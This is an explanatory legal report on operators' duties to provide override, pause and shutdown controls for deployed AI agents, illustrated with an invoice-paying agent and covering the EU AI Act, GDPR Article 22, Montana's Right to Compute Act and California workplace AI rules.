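# Operator duties to provide override and shutdown controls for deployed AI systems

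## What override and shutdown controls are, and who operates an AI system

Override and shutdown controls let people correct or halt an AI system that is already in use. An override is a human decision that replaces or reverses one the system made, and the system may keep running afterwards. A stop halts the system or one of its functions, and a stop of the whole system is a shutdown. The control may be a button on a screen, a setting in an administrator's menu, a lever on a machine, or a phone number that somebody answers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists the ability to override an output separately from the ability to halt the system in a safe state (one in which it causes no further harm).

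These controls matter more now that businesses hand whole tasks to AI agents, systems that work by taking actions through software tools or machines. A chatbot's wrong answer usually causes harm only once a person acts on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, points out that an agent can cause harm directly. The usual term in politics, "kill switch", is imprecise. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, with Lisa Klaassen, 2026) finds it unclear who would trigger such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A business with a single agent in its accounts department faces the same uncertainties on a smaller scale.

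### Six controls over one invoice agent

A company might let an AI agent pay its bills. The agent watches a mailbox, reads each vendor's invoice, matches it to the company's records and releases the money itself. Products already on sale do most of this. The Payables Agent in Microsoft's accounting program, Business Central, turns an emailed PDF into a purchase invoice, though it does not post documents to the ledger. An agent from the purchasing-software firm Coupa assembled 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. A person or a separate system still has to approve the release.

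The mildest control is to reject a single decision before it takes effect. For example, if an invoice-processing agent misreads $4,800 as $48,000, a clerk can correct the draft and let the process continue. In Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities in Tasks pane*, steps that need a person appear at the top of a list, and the agent continues once the person selects "Confirm". Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* says that any new vendor the agent adds is automatically blocked until someone with authority unblocks it. These controls depend on the agent waiting for an answer. An instruction that the clerk types in applies only to that step and does not carry over to later runs, so the agent could make the same mistake on the next invoice with the same layout.

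Reversing a completed payment is harder because banking rules restrict it. On ACH, the US network for batch bank transfers, a company may reverse a payment only for a short list of errors: a duplicate, the wrong recipient, the wrong amount, certain wrong dates, and some payroll credits to people who have left their jobs. In *Reversals and Enforcement*, Nacha, which writes the network's rules, sets a limit of five banking days after settlement, and the recipient's bank may send back a reversal that falls outside the rules. If the agent pays the intended amount to the intended account on the intended day, but the goods never arrive, none of the listed errors seems to apply.

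Instant payments are even harder to reverse. The Clearing House (2023), which owns the RTP network, says nobody can cancel, reverse or recall a payment on it once the other side has accepted the payment. The sender's bank can only ask for the money back. Payments on FedNow, the Federal Reserve's rival service, are also irrevocable, and both services take payments of up to $10 million, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services*. So an operator that lets its agent use instant payments has already mostly given up the ability to reverse them, whatever controls the agent's own software has.

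Pausing means halting the agent with the intention of letting it resume. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* describes an "Active" toggle that someone can turn off and later turn on again. The "Stop" button on a single task works differently, because a stopped task cannot restart. A clerk who only wants ten minutes to check a suspicious invoice, and who presses "Stop", has ended the task for good. (The software does ask for confirmation first.)

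The company may instead remove only the agent's permission to release funds, so that it can still read and draft. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* describes a similar case, an accounts payable agent that reconciles invoices but has to escalate before any money moves. Microsoft's agent has its own user account, like an employee, and its permission sets determine which data and screens it can use. An administrator has to disable the agent before adding or deleting those sets, so in that product even a partial restriction requires stopping the agent briefly.

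In Microsoft's product, a "Stop all tasks" command ends every active task at once. But the agent opens a new task for each invoice that comes in, so a full shutdown presumably also requires somebody to turn off the toggle. A task stopped midway can leave incomplete or unwanted results, and the remedy depends on how far the task had got.

Some products offer less than this. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others run autonomously with no documented stop: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. This is a handicap because a manager will hesitate longer to halt the agent that pays bills if that also means switching off the one that answers customers. The survey relied on public documents and correspondence with developers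 and did not test the controls, so some products may have controls that it did not find.

The last step is returning the work to people. Invoices still fall due while the agent is off, so the company needs a fallback, meaning another way to get the work done. Somebody has to know which bills the agent already paid and have access to the company's bank account. Good records help with this. Microsoft's software keeps a timeline of each stopped task until someone deletes it, and labels everything the agent did with the agent's own user ID. These records are of little use unless someone in the office still knows how to run a payment batch.

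### Who can reach which control

Four groups are involved with or affected by a deployed AI system, and their access to its override and shutdown controls is very uneven. The model supplier develops the AI model or provides the system built on it. The operator puts the system into use. Customers and users deal with it directly, and bystanders are affected by it without having dealt with it.

| Role | In the invoice example | Controls within reach |
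|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The firm that sells the agent, and the developer of the model inside it | Changing the agent's code and built-in instructions; cutting off access for many operators at once |
| Operator | The company whose bills the agent pays | All six, as far as the product and the banks allow, through staff with the right permissions |
| Customer or user | The clerk who handles the agent's tasks; the vendor who sends invoices | For the clerk, rejecting a step or stopping a task; for the vendor, usually only a request to the operator |
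| Affected bystander | The vendor's employees, whose wages depend on the payment | None, beyond a complaint |

The supplier's controls can take effect without the operator's consent. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality at that scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A business that used either model to process invoices would have needed its fallback that day, even if nothing had gone wrong in its own operations.

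The operator cannot access every part of the product it uses. Microsoft writes the Payables Agent's basic instructions into code that users do not see. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on HubSpot's platform as a joint product of the platform and the business using it, where HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

Within an operator, each employee's control over the agent depends on their permissions. In Microsoft's product, staff with only ordinary access can review and confirm the agent's steps, but changing the mailbox or deactivating the agent requires a separate "Can configure" right. If duplicate payments start going out on a Saturday, the company's ability to shut the agent down may depend on whether anyone on duty has that right.

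Users of other agents may be unable to intervene while a task is running. Staufer and colleagues name two web-browsing agents, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, that don't let the user intervene between the request and the result. They also list six business platforms on which an event, such as a new email, can trigger a deployed agent that then finishes its task without any human involvement. Bystanders have the least control. The Austrian regulator RTR notes in *Actors*, its overview of the roles in the AI Act, that neither "users" nor "affected persons" count as actors under the Act. A bystander who wants to stop the system has to find someone at the operator and persuade them to do it.

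### What "operator" means

Three groups use the word "operator" to mean different things. In EU law it covers nearly everyone in the supply chain. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an operator as any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A "deployer" is a person, company, public authority or other body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Someone who has an AI agent pay their household electricity bill is therefore not a deployer.

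AI companies use "operator" more narrowly. Anthropic distinguishes "the operators who build on our API" (the interface through which other firms' software calls the model) from itself and from end users. In the robotaxi business, an operator is often an individual at a desk. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven self-driving vehicle companies in 2026, uses "Remote Assistance Operators" for the off-site workers who help cars through difficult situations. Waymo has about 70 such workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

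From here on, "operator" means the business or public body that puts an AI system into use under its own authority, which the EU calls a "deployer". Waymo is an operator, and its 70 remote assistance workers are its staff. A software firm that builds an invoice agent on Claude and sells it to other companies is an operator in Anthropic's vocabulary, but here it counts among the model suppliers, and its customers are the operators. A company that builds an agent and uses it to pay its own bills is both supplier and operator.

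### Where the duties come from

An operator's duty to provide a control, or to help someone use it, can come from statute, contract or the law of negligence. Statutes such as the AI Act, and the regulations made under them, bind everyone within their scope whether or not they agreed, and a public authority usually enforces them. A contract binds the parties who made it. The invoice company's model supplier might promise the company that a stop command will take effect within a minute, and the company might promise its vendors a contact who can correct a payment, but the vendors' employees would not be party to either contract.

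Negligence fills some of that gap. It is the part of private law that makes people pay for harm they caused by carelessness, and it can apply between strangers. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a British legal expert group, published a statement on how English law deals with harm from AI. The statement is careful but, as Stevens & Bolton note, does not bind courts. It starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable, which means responsibility has to fall on the people and companies around it. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), contract will generally be the main way of dividing liability within an AI supply chain, and negligence will often determine who is liable where no relevant contract exists.

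A claim in negligence has four elements, and the claimant has to prove every one.

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm that person.
- **Breach:** the defendant fell short of reasonable care.
- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between the two is close enough in law.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a kind of harm for which the law gives compensation.

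Suppose the invoice agent sends a vendor's money to the wrong account, the vendor collapses, and its employees lose a month's wages. The employees' negligence claim would probably fail at the first element because their loss is purely financial. English law does not generally allow a negligence claim for such a loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. A pedestrian injured by a robotaxi does not face that obstacle.

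Breach would depend on what a reasonable company would have done, for instance whether it would have authorized someone on the weekend shift to deactivate the agent. A claim can fail on causation even if the company was plainly careless. If the payment went out over an instant network and settled before anyone could have noticed the error, the lack of a working stop button did not cause that loss, though it may well have caused later ones. If the clerk catches the error in time, there is no damage and therefore no claim, however bad the controls were.

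Freshfields reports the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. In the Taskforce's view, much also depends on how closely someone supervised the system or should have done.

The company with the invoice agent faces three questions. The first is whether the clerk's "Stop" button is enough, or whether the law also requires a way to shut down the whole agent and a person entitled to use it. The second is whether the company must keep someone available to answer and act when a vendor phones on a Friday evening to report that the same invoice has gone out four times. The third is whether the company can simply stop answering that phone line on weekends if it has staffed it every weekend for a year without any obligation to do so, and vendors have come to rely on it.

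## Which override duties the law already imposes

An EU company that lets an AI agent pay its bills probably has no duty under the AI Act to provide a stop button. The Act's override and shutdown duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and paying suppliers is not a high-risk use. If the company also has the agent rate the performance of its accounts clerks, the duties probably do apply, because managing employees is a high-risk use. An operator therefore has to establish what its system is for before it can work out who must supply which control, and from what date.

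The EU has enacted detailed duties for high-risk systems but postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, so as of December 2026 most of the Act's obligations for operators have not taken effect. Data protection law already gives some people a right to human intervention. In the United States, the rules come mainly from the states and are limited.

A duty to have a control is different from a duty to use it. A company can have a working stop button and not press it while an AI agent pays the same invoice four times. Much of the legislation concerns whether a control exists, and only a few provisions require anyone to use it.

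### Is the system high-risk?

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The first applies when the system is a product covered by EU safety legislation, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment before it goes on sale. The second depends on the system's intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists use cases in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and training, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system that works in one of these areas qualifies this way only if its purpose matches a listed use.

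For infrastructure, that means acting as a safety component in, for example, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI systems used solely for convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A program that schedules a waterworks' pumps to save electricity would presumably fall outside the definition if a fault in it could not make anyone ill, while a program that sets the chlorine dose would still be covered.

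Article 6 exempts a system with a listed use if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, prepares for an assessment, or detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before marketing the system, and the authorities can ask to see that documentation. An operator should probably ask too, because if the provider is wrong, the operator may be using a high-risk system without any of the controls the law requires.

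Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if an employee approves its output, though operators sometimes assume otherwise. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that there is no exemption for having a human in the loop. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that this is because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an operator can't also use that oversight to argue that a system is not high-risk.

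Splitting the work between several agents doesn't avoid the classification either. Suppose one agent collects job applications, another scores them and a third drafts the rejection letters. Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would treat all three as one system and classify it by their combined purpose. The draft is not binding and may change after consultation.

An operator whose system is not high-risk still has to check other laws. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a clause that lets EU countries keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers, so a national employment statute could require a control that the AI Act does not. Separate rules also cover machines, trading systems and robotaxis.

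### What the provider must build in

The "provider" of a high-risk system must make it stoppable. The provider is the business that develops the system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. This is usually the operator's model supplier. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's current edition, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

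Under the article, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Finally, they must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

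A literal button is therefore unnecessary. A documented command or a key switch could do the job, as long as the system ends up in a safe state. But the article sets no time limit for the halt and does not define a safe state, which for an exam-marking program might just mean that it issues no more grades, and for a system controlling gas pressure means something much harder to achieve. Technical standards ought to supply the detail. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned "harmonised" standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it deals with quality management. (A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so the missing standards leave providers guessing.)

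Article 14 also reserves its controls for the overseers whom the operator appoints. It gives people affected by the system, such as a rejected job applicant or a family whose heating fails, no control of their own and no right to have an overseer use one.

Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at Wardyński & Partners, argues in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) that the provision on reversing an AI system's output does not require every output to be reversible. He reasons that such a requirement would in effect ban high-risk systems that do irreversible things, including some medical devices and systems that run infrastructure. In his view, the provision aims only to prevent undesirable effects, and a provider can meet it either by making the output reversible or by letting a person decide not to use the system before the effect occurs.

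The wording seems to support Wojdyło, since the article joins these options with "or". If an output can't be undone, his reading still requires a person to see each case before the system acts on it. His example is a system that watches several thousand students sitting an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. A removed student has lost the exam even if the decision is reversed the next day, so the overseer needs to see each proposed removal, with enough time to examine it. If students could resit without any disadvantage, Wojdyło would accept checking only some cases after the event, such as removals that students had challenged.

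Instant payments raise the same problem as the exam. Nobody can cancel an instant payment, so a cancel button would be useless. If the invoice agent were a high-risk system, the clerk would therefore have to approve each payment before release.

The power to stop a system may require less of the overseer's attention, since it does not by itself imply that somebody watches every decision. Wojdyło thinks monitoring the running system is the safest way to meet that part of Article 14. He does not rule out more distant supervision, because the aim may only be to correct the system's future behaviour. On this view, an operator could let a CV-ranking system run for a week and review its overall results on Friday, provided someone could then halt it.

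Article 14 requires these powers "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a low-risk tool needs only occasional checks. Wojdyło warns against using those words as an excuse to leave a control out, and accepts that some fast systems will have to become slower. That is easy to accept in an exam hall, but much harder in the control of an electricity grid, where the system may be useful because it acts before a person could. Wojdyło concedes that checking each action there may be very difficult, and the Act doesn't say how to resolve the conflict between speed and oversight.

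In one case, the law does dictate how operators must use the control. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before the operator acts on it. EU or national law may waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

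### What the provider may leave to the operator

Article 14(3) lets a provider build safeguards into the software where technically feasible, identify measures for the operator to carry out, or do both. For instance, the provider of a CV-screening system might supply a pause command and leave the operator to put someone on each shift who has permission to use it. The provider could also tell the operator to keep a way of processing applications by hand.

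The instructions for use make this binding. They must describe the oversight measures, as Wojdyło points out in *In Principle*, and Article 26 obliges the operator to follow the instructions when using the system. So if the provider writes that a trained person must review every rejection within a day, the operator is legally required to arrange that review, even though no legislature voted on the requirement. A business that compares products on price alone may later find that the cheaper one requires far more staff for oversight.

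There should be a limit to how much the provider can shift this way. Article 14(4) still requires it to deliver a system that overseers can intervene in or interrupt. A provider that supplied no means of halting its system, and only told customers to arrange one, would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement. Article 26(3) leaves the operator free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's measures, so it could give the job to a shift supervisor or create a new post.

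### What Article 26 asks of the operator

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the operator's main duties. An operator of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who has completed the training but lacks permission to deactivate the system, and would be disciplined for doing it anyway, does not seem to have the necessary authority.

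The operator must also monitor the system according to its instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. If a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the operator must tell those people that it is in use. These duties don't let the people affected stop the system, but someone who doesn't know that an AI system was involved is unlikely to ask for an override.

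Much of the Act concerns human oversight, but In Principle sets out a serious argument that operators don't have to exercise it. The Act never states that deployers shall ensure effective oversight while a system is in use. Article 26(2) can be read as a rule about whom to choose if the operator decides to have an overseer. Article 26(3) refers to the deployer's freedom to organise its resources. The two-person check for biometric matches looks like an express exception, which would be unnecessary if human verification were already the general rule.

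Wojdyło thinks this reading is wrong, and he has the better of it. The Act's preamble treats human oversight as necessary to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which makes little sense if every operator may dispense with it. The duty to follow the instructions brings in whatever oversight measures they contain. Article 27, which makes some operators assess the effect of a system on fundamental rights, also has them describe how they carry out the oversight measures, and so seems to assume that they have a duty to carry them out. One weakness remains. If a negligent provider leaves oversight out of the instructions, the argument from the instructions fails and the operator's duty rests on the brief wording of Article 26(2). (That wording is, to be fair, "shall assign".)

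Article 26(5) contains the clearest duty to use a control. An operator must suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act).

Suppose a personnel manager notices that a CV-screening system has rejected nearly every applicant who took a career break to raise children. The manager can override individual rejections, but if the pattern gives the company reason to suspect discrimination, the company must stop using the system. This duty does not require proof, only reason to consider that a risk may exist. The article does not specify when use may resume, so the company would be wise to agree on that with the provider and the authority and record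 why it thinks the problem is over.

The wording has a gap, or is at least odd. The duty to suspend applies when use "in accordance with the instructions" may create the risk. A company that has ignored the instructions has already breached another part of the article, and the remedy for that breach is to follow them. But it would be strange if ignoring the instructions weakened a company's duty to stop when harm is occurring.

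The reporting order is stricter for serious incidents, where the operator must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the provider's own reporting rules apply to the operator. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. The article does not mention suspension when it gives them this relief, so a bank should assume it still has to stop a dangerous system.

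A separate duty applies to police forces that use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect's face. They need authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to court review. If the authority refuses, they must stop the use at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

### When the operator becomes the provider

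An operator can become responsible for building the stop control as well as using it. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways this happens: the operator puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. In each case, the law treats the operator as the provider, which makes it subject to the design duties in Article 14.

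For most businesses, changing an AI system's purpose is the most likely way to become a provider without realising it. Data Protection Report gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs or manage employees' performance. A company can now do that in an afternoon with a general-purpose AI tool and some written instructions. It then becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, though it may think of itself as a customer configuring software. It must ensure that an overseer can bring the system to a halt in a safe state, and it keeps its duties as an operator. Rebranding is less risky if the contract is clear, because Article 25 allows the parties to agree on a different allocation of the provider's obligations.

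The original provider no longer counts as the provider of the changed system, but it normally still has to help. Since the 2026 amendments, this duty has included supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. A company needs this information to know what happens when it halts the agent halfway through a task.

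But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An operator should look for such a clause before building anything. If it builds despite the clause, it will have to meet Article 14 without any right to the original provider's documents. Another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That paragraph has no such exclusion, and it is unclear how the two provisions fit together. The European Union added both to the list of duties whose breach can lead to fines.

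What counts as a "substantial modification" is also unsettled. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, starts from the premise that AI systems change often. It reports that the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI regulation, is preparing guidelines on such modifications and on responsibilities along the supply chain. According to Data Protection Report, the modification route is generally closed to customers of off-the-shelf tools with a specific function, presumably because those customers can't alter much.

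### When the EU duties begin

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because of product safety law. Legislators postponed the rules because of delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission had proposed that the rules start once it decided that the standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the Council wanted fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so the duties will start on those dates even if the standards are not ready.

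The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date, until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so it also covers copies that customers buy later. It covers all operators as the Act broadly defines them, including deployers.

This concession could matter more than the postponement. A firm might buy a CV-screening system whose first copy reached the market in October 2027, run it unchanged for ten years, and never have to provide the stop function required by Article 14 or the trained overseer required by Article 26. But few AI products stay unchanged for that long. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change in design, though the text leaves this open. An operator relying on the concession should know which version it is running and ask its supplier to warn it before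 any redesign. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design never changes.

Where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well, the Commission may limit the application of Article 14, and it has until August 2, 2027 to specify the cases. This power does not cover Article 26. Most of this regime will no longer apply to AI in machinery, which will get its requirements through the EU's Machinery Regulation instead.

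A business can ask suppliers for a stop command before the duties begin. Contracts signed in 2026 may still be running by then, and a supplier is more likely to agree to add the command before the sale than afterwards. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 14, 25 and 26, which should settle some of the doubts described above.

### A right to human intervention that already applies

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Article 14 of the AI Act gives them no such right. The GDPR rule applies whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act.

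*The Deployment of an AI System*, a chapter from a training text for data protection professionals, explains how the European Court of Justice has read the rule broadly. In the *Schufa* case, about a German credit-scoring company, the court accepted that producing a score can itself be a "decision" if it guides what others then do. The court also treated the right as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody objects. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

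An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This requires a reviewer who can change the result. It is close to a duty to use an override, since the operator can't ignore the request, but the reviewer may reach the same conclusion after reviewing the case.

The invoice company might not expect this rule to apply, because most of its vendors are companies, which Article 22 does not protect. But if the agent refuses on its own to pay a freelance translator who needs the money for rent, one could argue that the refusal is a significant automated decision about a person. If that argument holds, the company would legally need a clerk with the power to release the payment, even though the AI Act does not require a stop button for the agent.

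### How Montana removed a shutdown duty

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act. Montana came close to passing a direct shutdown duty in 2025, when Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced Senate Bill 212. The bill originally contained this duty even though it was mainly about protecting the use of computers from regulation.

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applied to critical infrastructure facilities controlled wholly or partly by an AI system. The deployer had to be able to disable the AI system's control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". When carrying out a full shutdown, the deployer had to consider the disruption it might cause. The deployer also had to adopt a risk management policy, review it every year and test it. The policy had to include a fallback so the facility could keep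 running without the AI system.

The provision was short but fairly good. It reflected the fact that turning off the AI system at a waterworks is of little use if nobody can then run the waterworks. It required the deployer to have a way to disable the system, but left the deployer to decide when to use it.

None of that became law. The enacted *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy, for which the deployer must consider guidance from a recognised framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the title, "requiring a risk management policy" replaced "requiring shutdown capabilities". Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on April 16, 2025, and it took effect on approval.

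| | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system controlling a critical infrastructure facility | Only a "critical" AI system controlling one |
| Ability to disable the AI | Required, with a return to human control | Not required |
| Fallback | Required | Not mentioned |
| Testing and yearly review | Required | Not mentioned |
| Timing of the policy | Not stated | "After deploying the system" |
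| Effect of a federal plan | Not mentioned | A plan made under federal requirements counts as compliance |

The provision, now in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the deployer to develop its policy after deploying the system, but sets no deadline. A power plant could apparently hand over control to an AI system and consider the risks only later. A court might find a policy with no shutdown procedure inadequate under the duty to be "reasonable", but the text doesn't explicitly require such a procedure.

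The scope also shrank. Montana law lists 22 categories of critical infrastructure, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). But the act now covers only AI systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one, and it doesn't define that term. Opening a dam's floodgate is surely a consequential decision in ordinary English, but the act also excludes narrow procedural tasks and several other functions, in terms very close to the exceptions in Article 6 of the EU AI Act.

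The act's examples of compelling interests also changed. State and local government must show such an interest before restricting the lawful private use of computing. The first example in the original bill was ensuring that someone could shut down the AI system at a critical facility and return the facility to human control. In the final version, it is ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still defend a future shutdown rule, but it would have to do so without the justification the original bill provided.

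Other states may impose even fewer duties. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, has published a *Right to Compute Act* that closely follows Montana's wording. But it drops the section on infrastructure and mentions a risk management policy only as an example of a compelling government interest. A state that passed the model unchanged would place no duty on operators, not even to write a policy. An operator in a state with a "right to compute" law can't tell from the law's name or early reports about the bill whether a shutdown duty survived, so it needs to read the statute as passed.

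### Human decisions in California, and rules elsewhere

California has instead regulated particular decisions. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that he had signed several laws to protect workers from the risks of AI (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). One of them, Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars an AI system from disciplining or firing a worker on its own (Hale, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026).

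An employer could hardly satisfy such a rule with a stop button, because the rule applies to each dismissal and the button might go unused while the system dismissed people. A person has to take part before each decision is made, so the employer must use human judgment, not merely have it available. How much protection the rule gives will depend on how closely that person has to look, since a manager who approves forty dismissals in ten minutes has, in a sense, taken part in all of them.

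Newsom also signed a law in September that requires operators of AI chatbots to assess the risks before releasing them. An assessment might well lead a company to add a shutdown control, but the assessment requirement does not oblige it to.

Operators should check Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's AI regulations if they are active in those places. Words such as "oversight" and "review" need careful reading in these laws, because they can describe someone who can change a result or someone who only receives a report about it. An operator should look for the verb the law uses for its duty. "Enable" usually points to a duty to have a control, "suspend" to a duty to use it, and "develop a policy" may require neither.

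### Who must supply what

The two EU start dates in the table are December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for products, subject to the concession for older systems.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must supply or do | For whom | From when | Have or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider of a high-risk system, including an operator that has become one | A system that people can override and bring to a halt in a safe state | The operator's overseers | The two EU start dates | Have |
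| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Operator of remote biometric identification | Separate checks by two competent people before acting on a match, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum work | The person identified | December 2, 2027 | Use |
| AI Act, Article 26(1) and (2) | Operator of a high-risk system | The oversight measures in the instructions; overseers with competence, training, authority and support | People at risk from the system | The two EU start dates | Have, and on the better reading use |
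| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Operator of a high-risk system | Suspension of use when there is reason to suspect a risk, with notice to the provider or distributor and the authority | People at risk from the system | The two EU start dates | Use |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Operator that makes significant decisions about people solely by automated means | Human intervention on request, where it relies on a contract or consent | The person affected | Already applies | Use, on request |
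| Montana, SB 212 as enacted | Deployer of a critical AI system that controls critical infrastructure | A reasonable risk management policy, written after deployment | Nobody named | April 16, 2025 | Neither |
| California, "No Robo Bosses Act" | Employer | A human part in decisions to discipline or fire | The worker | Signed by September 30, 2026 | Use |

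## Dividing control with the model supplier and preparing for an ordered shutdown

Most operators rent the model inside their AI system, so they share the power to stop the system with others. The supplier can cut off access to the model, and a government with authority over the supplier can order it to do so. An operator needs to know which shutdown controls it holds, which ones others hold, and how it would continue its work if someone else stopped the system.

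### Who can stop what

How control is divided between the operator and the supplier depends mainly on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the operator sends requests over the internet and the supplier answers them, so either can end the operator's use of the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, never leave the supplier's machines.

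Using the model through the operator's own account with a cloud company gives little extra protection, although it looks more independent. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both through its Bedrock service and through Anthropic's own platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). When Anthropic had to withdraw the model in June 2026, it asked AWS to revoke access for every Bedrock user, according to the website The State of AI. Resellers had to withdraw it too, and Vercel told its users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return.

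An operator that runs a model on its own machines can always cut the power. The supplier can withhold updates, but it can disable the model only if the software regularly checks for a valid licence or has some other remote control built in. If the supplier has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the supplier can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

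| Where the model runs | What the operator can stop | What the supplier can stop | Likely effect of a government order to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's servers | Its own agents, accounts and credentials | The model, for one customer or for everyone | The service ends at once |
| Operator's cloud account | The same, plus its cloud permissions | The model, through the cloud company | The service ends, and may return later than the supplier's own |
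| Operator's machines, under licence | The whole system | Updates, and the model if it has a remote control | The model may keep running, though perhaps not lawfully |
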